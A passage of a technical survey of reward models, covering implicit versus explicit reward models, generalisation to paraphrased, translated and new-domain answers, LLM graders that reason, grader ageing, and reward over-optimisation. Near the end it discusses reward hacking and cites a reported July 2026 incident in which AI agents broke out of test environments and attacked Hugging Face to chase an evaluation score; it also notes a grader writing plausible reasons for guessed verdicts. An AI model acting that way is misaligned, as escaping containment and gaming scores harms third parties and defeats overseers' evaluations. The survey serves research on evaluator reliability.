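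Razin and colleagues prove that the argument doesn't carry over to the accuracy of reward models. They construct an implicit model that recognises correct answers perfectly. To do this, they multiply the starting model's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ more than every wrong answer to the same prompt.

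The model may still almost never write a correct answer, because the score measures the change in an answer's probability, not the probability itself. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.46, the multiplier is about 100, so if the starting model produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new one does so at most once in ten million.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. An experiment tested whether it would, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is easy, but finding one is hard in general. The researchers generated 1,000 networks of ten points for training and 200 for testing. Each prompt described a network, with a valid round trip as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer.

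Starting from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, the explicit reward model reached 98.0% accuracy on the test networks and the implicit one reached 99.3%. The implicit model had learned to verify round trips but not to generate them. When the researchers had it write one for each training and test network, none was valid.

Every answer in this experiment lists the same ten numbers in some order, so the test answers contain no unfamiliar words. The same researchers' alternative explanation is that implicit models perform poorly when answers contain unfamiliar words.

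### Why matching words matter

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has one vector of weights for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it multiplies each vector by the hidden representation of the text so far and converts the results into probabilities. If the hidden representations are frozen, training an implicit reward model changes only these vectors.

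The update formula therefore compares two answers token by token. For every position k in the new answer and every position l in the chosen one, it multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s.

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the new answer's token in the chosen answer's context, and q is the probability of the chosen answer's token in the new answer's context. The overlap s is the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over the whole vocabulary. Summing over all pairs of positions, subtracting the same sum for the rejected answer, and multiplying the result by η g β² gives the approximate change in score.

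If "yes" and "sure" each have probability ½ in both contexts, the overlap s is ¼ + ¼ = ½. When "yes" appears in both the chosen answer and the new one, ρ is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. When the new answer has "sure" instead, ρ is 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½. If the contexts are similar, training on "yes" therefore lowers "sure" as much as it raises "yes".

This happens because tokens compete for the same probability. A synonym of the chosen token loses the most because it is likely to appear in the same position. An answer that means the same as a chosen one can therefore lose score, and one that means the same as a rejected answer can gain. In an explicit reward model, "yes" and "sure" would probably have similar representations as complete answers, so both would gain.

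The variant that uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score avoids most of this problem. Razin and colleagues also derive its update and find that it depends on the answers mainly through their representations. Training this variant adjusts the relative probabilities of the possible verdict tokens, and these tokens are the same however the answer is worded.

### A case where the implicit model can't generalise

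For a simplified setting, they prove a stronger result. The theorem assumes that

- hidden representations stay fixed during training;
- every training answer consists of a single token;
- both types of reward model are able to rank all training pairs correctly.

The step size must also be below a certain limit, and the test answers must be single tokens that never occurred as answers in training. Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training data perfectly. But the implicit model's accuracy on the test answers stays at 0.5 throughout training, however good the representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly.

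When the implicit model compares two single-token answers to the same prompt, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels out, so the loss depends only on the weight vectors of those two tokens. A token that was never an answer in training keeps its original vector, so any two such tokens have exactly equal scores. Every test pair is therefore a tie, which counts as ½.

The guarantee for the explicit model is conditional. In the example with correctness and length, training on the first comparison alone gives the max-margin vector (0.5, 0.5), which scores the wrong 300-word answer 1.5 and the correct 50-word answer 0.75. The theorem allows this mistake because it shows that an explicit model can apply what it learned to new words, but not that what it learned is right.

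However, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Shawn Im and Yixuan Li, 2025) proves that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to unseen prompts when the possible answers are the same as in training.

### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues tested whether the prediction holds when the whole network is trained, using statements from a dataset about personality traits. Each prompt asked whether the language model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: never", with only four wordings of each. They trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on 40 other prompts.

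With the original wordings, the explicit and implicit models were both 100% accurate, even on new prompts. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models ranked only 2.2% of pairs correctly on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave the same result.

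An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned something that made them reliably rank disagreement above agreement once the words changed. The update formula allows such reversals, whereas the theorem about single tokens predicts only ties.

The wording may have contributed to this result. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", and so do two of the four rejected answers. Training that makes "My" less likely as an opening word would directly lower the scores of the good paraphrases. This would still be reliance on tokens, but accuracy might have been closer to 50% with other paraphrases.

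The explicit models' success seems to come from the language models they started with. Before any reward training, the researchers computed the max-margin direction from the original answers and applied it to the paraphrases. This direction ranked all pairs correctly in models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% of pairs correctly in the others. The representations already placed different expressions of agreement on the same side, so a linear layer only needed to learn that direction.

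### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers that GPT-4 had rated, and another on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. They also used the mathematics and code sections of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

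| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
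| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | 47–49% | 43–48% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were more accurate on average on all versions of it. On the original and paraphrased answers, they were more accurate in every comparison across the six language models, with three training runs each. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and accepted 39.

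Still, the chat results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than they seem, because most of the gap between the explicit and implicit models was there before the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones, though the implicit models had less room to fall because they started closer to chance.

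Razin and colleagues also attribute the original gap to wording, because new answers from the same source have familiar kinds of content in different words. This explanation fits their theory, but the numbers alone don't prove it.

After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both scored 97% on held-out examples. On the mathematics section of RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8%, while the implicit ones fell to 51.5%, roughly the level of guessing. The researchers classify the change of dataset as a shift in wording within the same subject. But the two datasets may also differ in other ways, so this test is less controlled than the one using paraphrases.

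When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit models often did better. After training on chat, they led by 22 points on mathematics and 8 on code in RewardBench, and matched the explicit models on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they led by 14 points on code. Both types scored below 50% on chat after that training, so the small differences there mean little. If the explicit models' advantage elsewhere came simply from "better representations", it should have helped them here too. The researchers suspect other factors but leave the cause open.

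Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model ruled out two further explanations for the gap between explicit and implicit reward models. Explicit models use only the representation of the complete answer, while implicit ones also use those of its unfinished parts. However, an explicit model that averaged the representations at all positions behaved much like the ordinary one. The implicit score also includes the starting model's probability, but removing it made little difference.

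The implicit models' advantage in new subjects may depend on the training set-up. In a similar case studied by Lin and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code, while the implicit model scored 71.7%. When the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit model 73.6%.

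The two teams' results also differ on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues saw almost no gap between the types overall. They trained on far more comparisons than the other team, around 100,000 from UltraFeedback. A larger dataset covers more ways of wording an answer, so an implicit model might encounter fewer unfamiliar words and make fewer errors on them. Neither team tested this by varying the amount of training data.

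## How well do reward models judge unfamiliar prompts, answers and preferences?

Researchers use "out-of-distribution accuracy" to mean accuracy on material unlike the training data, which covers at least four situations. Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on pairs of English answers to cooking questions, where the better answer was usually the more accurate one.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
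|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Answers and standard | The questions are in French, the answers still in English |
| Answer style | Prompts and standard | The questions are in English, the answers in French or in bullet points |
| Domain | Standard | The questions and answers are about Python programming |
| Standard | Domain and answers | The user wants an explanation for a six-year-old, so a simpler answer is now the best |

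A reward model can detect a new standard only if it appears in the prompt. So the last case, like the first, involves a change of prompt, but the change should alter the ranking of the answers only in the last case.

### Translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested an existing reward model whose training data included human comparisons of English summaries. To change prompts and answers separately, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

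| Test material | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts and answers | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Translated answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration compares a reward model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A well-calibrated reward model is right in about 80% of the comparisons in which its confidence is 80%. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

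Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts. Part of the 6.6-point drop may come from the translation itself, since software can remove the differences in wording that made people prefer one summary to another.

In a second experiment, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When the answers were slightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they were severely damaged, confidence fell as well, and calibration was even better than on the original text, though the researchers admit it's unclear whether the human labels still hold at that point. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because the gap between the scores gives less warning of errors.

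Replacing the prompts with random words did less harm than the researchers had expected. A reward model that ignored the prompt altogether would show the same result, so it may not reflect robustness. Without a readable prompt, nobody can check whether a summary is faithful to it.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar material from the scores alone. They used −ln(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, which is high when both answers score low. It was higher for pairs with translated answers than for original pairs about 73% of the time, and for pairs with translated prompts 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too weak for reliable detection, but it's a little surprising that the method works at all, since the quantity depends on the additive constant in the scores that Bradley–Terry training leaves free. Modrzejewski and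 Radzikowski's pooling experiment is consistent with these results.

### From Python to American history

Reward models can appear to generalise well to new domains. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test datasets and trained reward models from Meta's LLaMA language models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. After training on Python problems, the largest model judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy. In most of these tests, the prompts and answers changed together, but the better answer was still the one that properly followed the instruction.

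The researchers used probes to test whether the reward models had learned to evaluate instruction-following. These are datasets that separate following the instruction from the features that usually accompany it. In a simplified version of one probe, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids answering in capitals and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Only "Dog", not "DOG", follows the instruction, because the money doesn't change what the instruction requires.

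A reward model trained on mathematics chose the obedient answer in 45.6% of cases. The same language model reached 91.9% after training on examples of the probe itself, so it could tell the two kinds of answer apart, but ordinary training hadn't made it use the distinction.

Clymer and colleagues report a relative measure for reward models trained on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. It converts to an accuracy of about 50% when there is money on offer, which is no better than chance. They describe the models as preferring disobedient answers, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

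The reward model failed systematically on another probe, where the prompts explicitly asked for wrong answers to science questions. The same conversion gives an accuracy of about 10%, meaning that the reward model chose the correct answer about nine times out of ten. In the training data, correct answers had also been the ones that followed the instruction, as in the "cue conflict" condition of the partial exposure test. The reward model had learned an attribute that worked in many domains but wasn't the intended one.

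To look for a pattern in the errors, the researchers compared the reward models with a crude baseline that needs no preference training. The baseline picks whichever answer the original language model gives the higher average probability per word or word piece. The 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test items, but with the correct labels on only 66%.

One explanation is that the reward models had learned to use probability as a cue. If so, they should have relied on it most after training on data where it worked well, but this correlation was weak (0.2). The researchers suspect instead that reward models more easily pick up features common in web text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, though they call their evidence for this weak.

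Larger models did better when the domain changed but, on average, no better on the probes. A few relevant training examples sometimes helped a lot. For one probe about sycophancy (pandering to the user), taking 6 of the 650 training examples from the probe was enough. But when the better answers were shorter in training and longer in the test, the reward model still favoured short answers even with 10% of its training examples taken from the test source.

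Clymer and colleagues also scored answers along a single direction in the language model's internal activations, the difference between the average activations for good and bad answers. Across the 15 hardest shifts, this method generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, though it was less accurate on familiar data. On 6 of the 15, it was still close to chance or worse.

### Can a reward model change its standard?

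Asking for wrong answers is an extreme and artificial change of standard. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a more ordinary one, in which different people want different styles of answer to the same question. The benchmark has 1,097 items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each item, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each attribute has five levels, and any two answers had to differ by at least 8 steps in total across the five attributes. Another language model then read all four answers and wrote a prompt for each, designed to make that answer the only suitable one. In one item, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one goes with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

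Finally, language models paraphrased each prompt twice, so each item has four answers and twelve prompts, three for each answer. Zhou and Li used software to check the correctness of the mathematics and code answers, so the choice between them should depend on style.

They score an evaluator in three ways:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the intended answer scores higher than one of the other three.
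- Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it scores higher than all three.
- Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt give exactly the same ranking of the four answers.

Using the same four answers with every prompt makes this a good test of whether a reward model can change its standard to suit the prompt. A model that ranked the answers in the same order every time would have 100% consistency but accuracy no better than chance. Its top-ranked answer would be the intended one for one prompt in four, giving a best-of-four accuracy of 25%. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, because every pair of answers comes up twice, with a different winner each time.

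| Evaluator | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking (by calculation) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring by the probability of a verdict word | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
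| Qwen3-235B, scoring answers one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring answers one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best evaluators adapt to the prompt, since no fixed ranking could score above 25% on best-of-four. But none of the 24 evaluators Zhou and Li tested picked the intended answer more than 49.3% of the time.

The Skywork model's best-of-four score was highest on chat (56.1%) and lowest on reasoning (42.0%). Zhou and Li suggest that mathematics and code leave less room for differences in style. Of two models with the same base, the explicit reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7% and the implicit one 55.4%, which fits the gap found on familiar chat data.

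Some of the low scores for graders that mark answers one at a time may come from ties. The scoring formula counts a tie as an error, and a grader that gives whole-number marks will often give two answers the same mark. This probably explains why one small grader scored only 43.8% on pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The consistency figures also show the effect of paraphrasing the prompts, whereas Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers. Even the Skywork model changed its ranking in 42% of cases when only the wording of the request changed. The measure is strict, because a swap between the two least suitable answers counts as much as a new winner. Still, when the small Qwen2.5-7B grader had to rank all four answers at once, it gave the same full ranking for all three wordings in only 1.6% of cases, compared with the 0.2% expected from random rankings.

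High consistency isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a reward model whose scores barely depend on the prompt will also score consistently when the prompt is paraphrased. Two implicit reward models were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, but had a pairwise accuracy of only about 55%.

A weakness of RMGAP is that language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the quality control. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the items by hand, but their main results include no human score, so it's hard to tell how far 49% is from what a careful person would achieve. The prompts also state the preference fairly openly, so a reward model that did well here might still fail to infer an unstated preference.

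### Does writing reasons first help?

All the evaluators in the early tests were scalar reward models, which output only a number. Generative reward models, which are LLM graders used in the same role, can write out their reasons before judging. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that scalar models in particular struggle with new domains, difficulty levels and formats of reasoning. They add that in some reasoning tasks, generative models usually do better than scalar ones with the same base model.

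Reasoning seems to explain part of this advantage, mainly in mathematics and code, and only with suitable training. Training data and access to search tools explain some of the other reported gains. The effect of overlap between training and test data is harder to determine.

The clearest comparison of scalar and generative evaluators is still *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), which built both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained them on the same preference data. In one experiment, this data came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out UltraInteract data but worse than random on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

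A generative model that gave only a verdict scored 70.8% on the same part of RewardBench, and one that learned to write reasons scored 87.2%. The second model's accuracy on familiar data, 90.2%, was a little lower than the scalar model's. At least 20 points of the improvement therefore came from letting a language model see both answers and name the better one, and writing reasons added another 16. The untrained Llama model reached 76.6% when it wrote reasons, so it already had much of this ability.

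The scalar model's collapse isn't typical, however. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models, which are also scalar, transferred almost perfectly from one mathematics dataset to another.

For general chat, the benefit of reasoning was much smaller. After training on UltraFeedback, the model that gave reasons scored 81.9% on RewardBench and the one that didn't scored 78.9%. The 81.9% comes from a majority vote over 32 sampled judgements. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points in this setting, so the two models might have scored about the same with a single judgement.

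The way the model learned to reason also mattered a lot. The most successful version was trained with DPO on its own sampled reasoning, to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one. A version trained only to imitate its own successful reasoning was hardly better than the untrained model. A third version learned from explanations written by a model that already knew the right verdict. It matched the DPO version on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge that writes out its reasons can evidently be as narrowly fitted to its training data as one that only gives a score.

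### Search tools, new data and overlap

A grader can't verify a long answer on medicine or science if the relevant facts are missing from its weights, however carefully it reasons. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, based on Qwen, that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it picks the better of two answers.

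To make training data, the researchers had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. This gave them 27,000 comparisons for training and new test sets on general knowledge, science and medicine.

On these test sets, RM-R1, a grader that reasons without tools, had an average accuracy of 54.2%. Further training on the same 27,000 comparisons raised it to 68.0%, and OpenReward reached 91.3%. So the data alone added about 14 points, and the tools and the training in how to use them added the other 23. But the test sets favour a grader with search, because they come from the same procedure as the training data and the tools search the same kinds of source that the questions came from.

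OpenReward's lead was smaller on two outside benchmarks, where it averaged 78.5%, compared with 70.5% for RM-R1 and 78.1% for RRM-7B, another reasoning grader, trained on 420,000 examples. Hu and colleagues found that RM-R1's training data overlapped substantially with RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, while OpenReward's hardly did. Overlap should raise a grader's score, so if anything it would have narrowed OpenReward's lead over RM-R1.

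OpenReward may not lead RM-R1 on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues report 77.7% for OpenReward and 68.3% for RM-R1, but *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.2% for an RM-R1 model with the same base, which would put OpenReward 7.5 points behind. The difference between the two RM-R1 scores is larger than most of the gains that papers in this field report, and might be due to different prompts or scoring rules.

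RightDiff is a generative reward model. It first lists the differences between two answers and separates those that matter, such as a factual error, from those that don't, such as length. It then turns the important differences into a rubric, judges both answers on each criterion and gives a verdict. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward only if its verdict is correct, and the reward is larger the better its differences and criteria match a reference list from a much larger language model.

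The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style distract an evaluator from content. ArmoRM, the best scalar model in the comparison, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.7%). Chen and colleagues claim to surpass all open-source reward models on the average of the two, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest scalar model in RMGAP. It also includes no scalar model trained on RightDiff's data, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the data. The main text also reports no check for overlap between the training data and the two benchmarks.

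Their experiments with different rewards are more informative, because the base model and the data stay the same and every version writes reasons.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding only the verdict | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewarding verdict and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

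Rewarding only the verdict raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score, and correct verdicts without the right evidence almost doubled. The researchers think the model learned to guess from superficial cues and then wrote plausible reasons for the guess. The last column can't fully confirm this, because the same kind of reference evidence is both the training target and the measure of success. But the drop on RM-Bench doesn't depend on that evidence, and it happened even though the model still wrote out differences, criteria and reasons for every verdict.

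## Do evaluators stay accurate when the models they grade change?

The tests in the previous section used fixed collections of prompts and answers. In practice, the answers keep changing. Developers release new models, which write answers unlike those in an evaluator's training data. Developers also optimise models against an evaluator, which leads the models to produce more of the answers it scores highly, including those it overrates. An evaluator can score a new model's answers too high or too low, but optimisation favours answers it scores too high.

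### Grading newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately fine-tuned LLM graders judge answers from newer models. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and psychology. Both sets have known answers.

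The answers came from open models released between June 2024 and March 2025. On DeepScaleR, the four weaker models solved 17–26% of problems per attempt, and the five stronger ones solved 42–50%. The weaker group represents older models and the stronger group represents newer ones, although their release dates overlap slightly.

Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model to the same question, so a grader couldn't succeed by recognising a model's style. The weak and strong sets covered the same questions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on DeepScaleR, but only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro. They left out each base model's own answers because a grader may favour answers from the model it was built on.

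GPT-4o wrote sample judgements with reasons, and the team used them to train graders in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the grader learns to imitate judgements that reach the right verdict. In DPO, it learns to prefer judgements with the right verdict over those with the wrong one. The third method combines SFT and DPO.

A grader scores a point only if it picks the correct answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing gives 25%. In the table, the "old" grader was trained on the weaker models' answers and the "new" grader on the stronger models' answers. The example column shows Mistral-24B with the combined recipe on DeepScaleR, and the last two columns give the range, in percentage points, over all base models and recipes.

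| Test | Difference in accuracy | Example | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stronger answers | Old grader: stronger answers minus weaker | 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Benefit of retraining | Stronger answers: new grader minus old | 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Judging older answers after retraining | Weaker answers: new grader minus old | 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
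| Shift back to older answers | New grader: weaker answers minus stronger | 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Unseen questions | Same kind of answers: unseen questions minus seen | 71.1 − 81.3 = −10.2 | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every old grader did worse on the stronger models' answers. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise to newer models, but their figures for the untrained base models suggest another cause. Without any fine-tuning, these models also lost 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points on DeepScaleR when the answers came from stronger models. That is an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the nine old graders. Stronger models' answers may simply be harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler. (The untrained models scored only 28–41%, so they also had less room to fall.)

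Comparing the old and new graders on the same answers gives better evidence that part of what a grader learns is specific to the kind of answer it trained on. In all 15 combinations of base model, recipe and dataset, the new graders' accuracy improved on the old graders' by more for the stronger models' answers than for the weaker models' answers. If the stronger models' answers were just better training material, the two gains should have been about equal. In 14 of the 15, the new graders were also less accurate on the weaker answers than on the stronger ones, although the untrained models were more accurate on the weaker answers.

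Most of the improvement from training carries over to stronger answers. With the combined recipe, the old graders were 17 to 28 points more accurate on these answers than the untrained models, which was 76% to 87% of the improvement that the new graders achieved. The study covered nine months of model releases, and the gap between old and new graders could well be larger for a grader that stays in use longer.

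### Retraining from scratch or continuing

For a developer who mainly needs to grade new models, retraining the grader on those models' answers was worthwhile in every combination, though with SFT alone the gain on DeepScaleR was only 0.3 to 2.0 points. The loss on older answers was usually smaller than the gain on newer ones. That loss matters most when scores must remain comparable over time, because replacing the grader can change an old model's result even when its answers haven't changed.

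Continuing to train the old grader on the new answers takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO, giving the old grader one pass through the new data, compared with three for the graders trained from scratch. Each cell gives accuracy on stronger answers, then on weaker ones.

| Base model | Old grader | Old grader with continued training | New grader |
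|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% / 39.4% | 37.2% / 40.1% | 40.9% / 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% / 56.4% | 54.8% / 55.3% | 59.2% / 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% / 68.6% | 66.1% / 66.8% | 69.7% / 66.3% |

The paper concludes that continued training largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but in its own results, graders retrained from scratch were still about 4 points more accurate on stronger answers for all three base models. The mistake seems to come from a mislabelled chart, which shows how much continued training improved on the old grader but labels it as the remaining gap between continued training and retraining.

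Continued training clearly helped only Llama. The result also depended on a DPO setting that controls how far the grader can move from its starting point. With a looser setting, the Mistral grader's accuracy on stronger answers fell to 62.4%, lower than the old grader it started from. More passes through the new data might have helped, but the study didn't test this.

It also didn't train a grader on old and new answers together. Mixing them is an obvious way to protect accuracy on older answers, though the small losses after retraining suggest that there is little accuracy to recover. We don't know whether mixing would reduce the gain on newer answers. A developer who knows which model wrote each answer could also keep both graders and use the appropriate one.

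### New questions

Unfamiliar questions often reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar answers did. The researchers compared unseen questions with training questions that had newly sampled answers, and accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 29 of 30 cases. The unseen questions weren't much harder in themselves, because the untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points.

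The grader presumably judged new attempts at familiar questions better because it had learned details of those questions, such as their correct final answers, rather than a general ability to check reasoning. This is useful if a benchmark's questions never change, since the grader can then train on them. But a developer who tests a grader only on familiar questions will overestimate how well it grades answers to new ones.

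The drop was generally smallest with SFT, but SFT isn't necessarily the best recipe. The new Mistral grader learned less with SFT, so its accuracy had less room to fall. It scored 47.7% on unseen questions with SFT and 71.1% with the combined recipe.

### Optimising against a reward model

The drops described so far come from models that developers built without regard to the grader. Optimising a model against an evaluator creates a different problem, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels for every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard.

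The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

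They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

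| Answers sampled per question (n) | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain, and 60,000 samples do worse than 16. A developer who sees only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 148. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more credible than if they had fitted it to all the results. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), fitted better.

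### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for positive noise, so the true score rises by only half a point, on average, for each extra proxy point, but it never falls.

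Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. The same problem occurred in the earlier two-feature example, where a wrong 1,000-word answer outscored the answer the labeler chose. However, this explanation is the researchers' interpretation, and they didn't examine which features the proxies overrated.

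Larger proxies and more training data both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. An optimised language model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that model. Its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

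They also excluded cases where a model deliberately manipulates its evaluator, because they considered the models of 2022 too weak to do so. That assumption now looks dated. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the company Hugging Face in pursuit of an evaluation score. The parallel is loose, since the agents weren't exploiting a reward model's errors on unusual text, but a curve fitted to errors that involve no deliberate manipulation would not predict such behaviour.

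### How far more comparisons help

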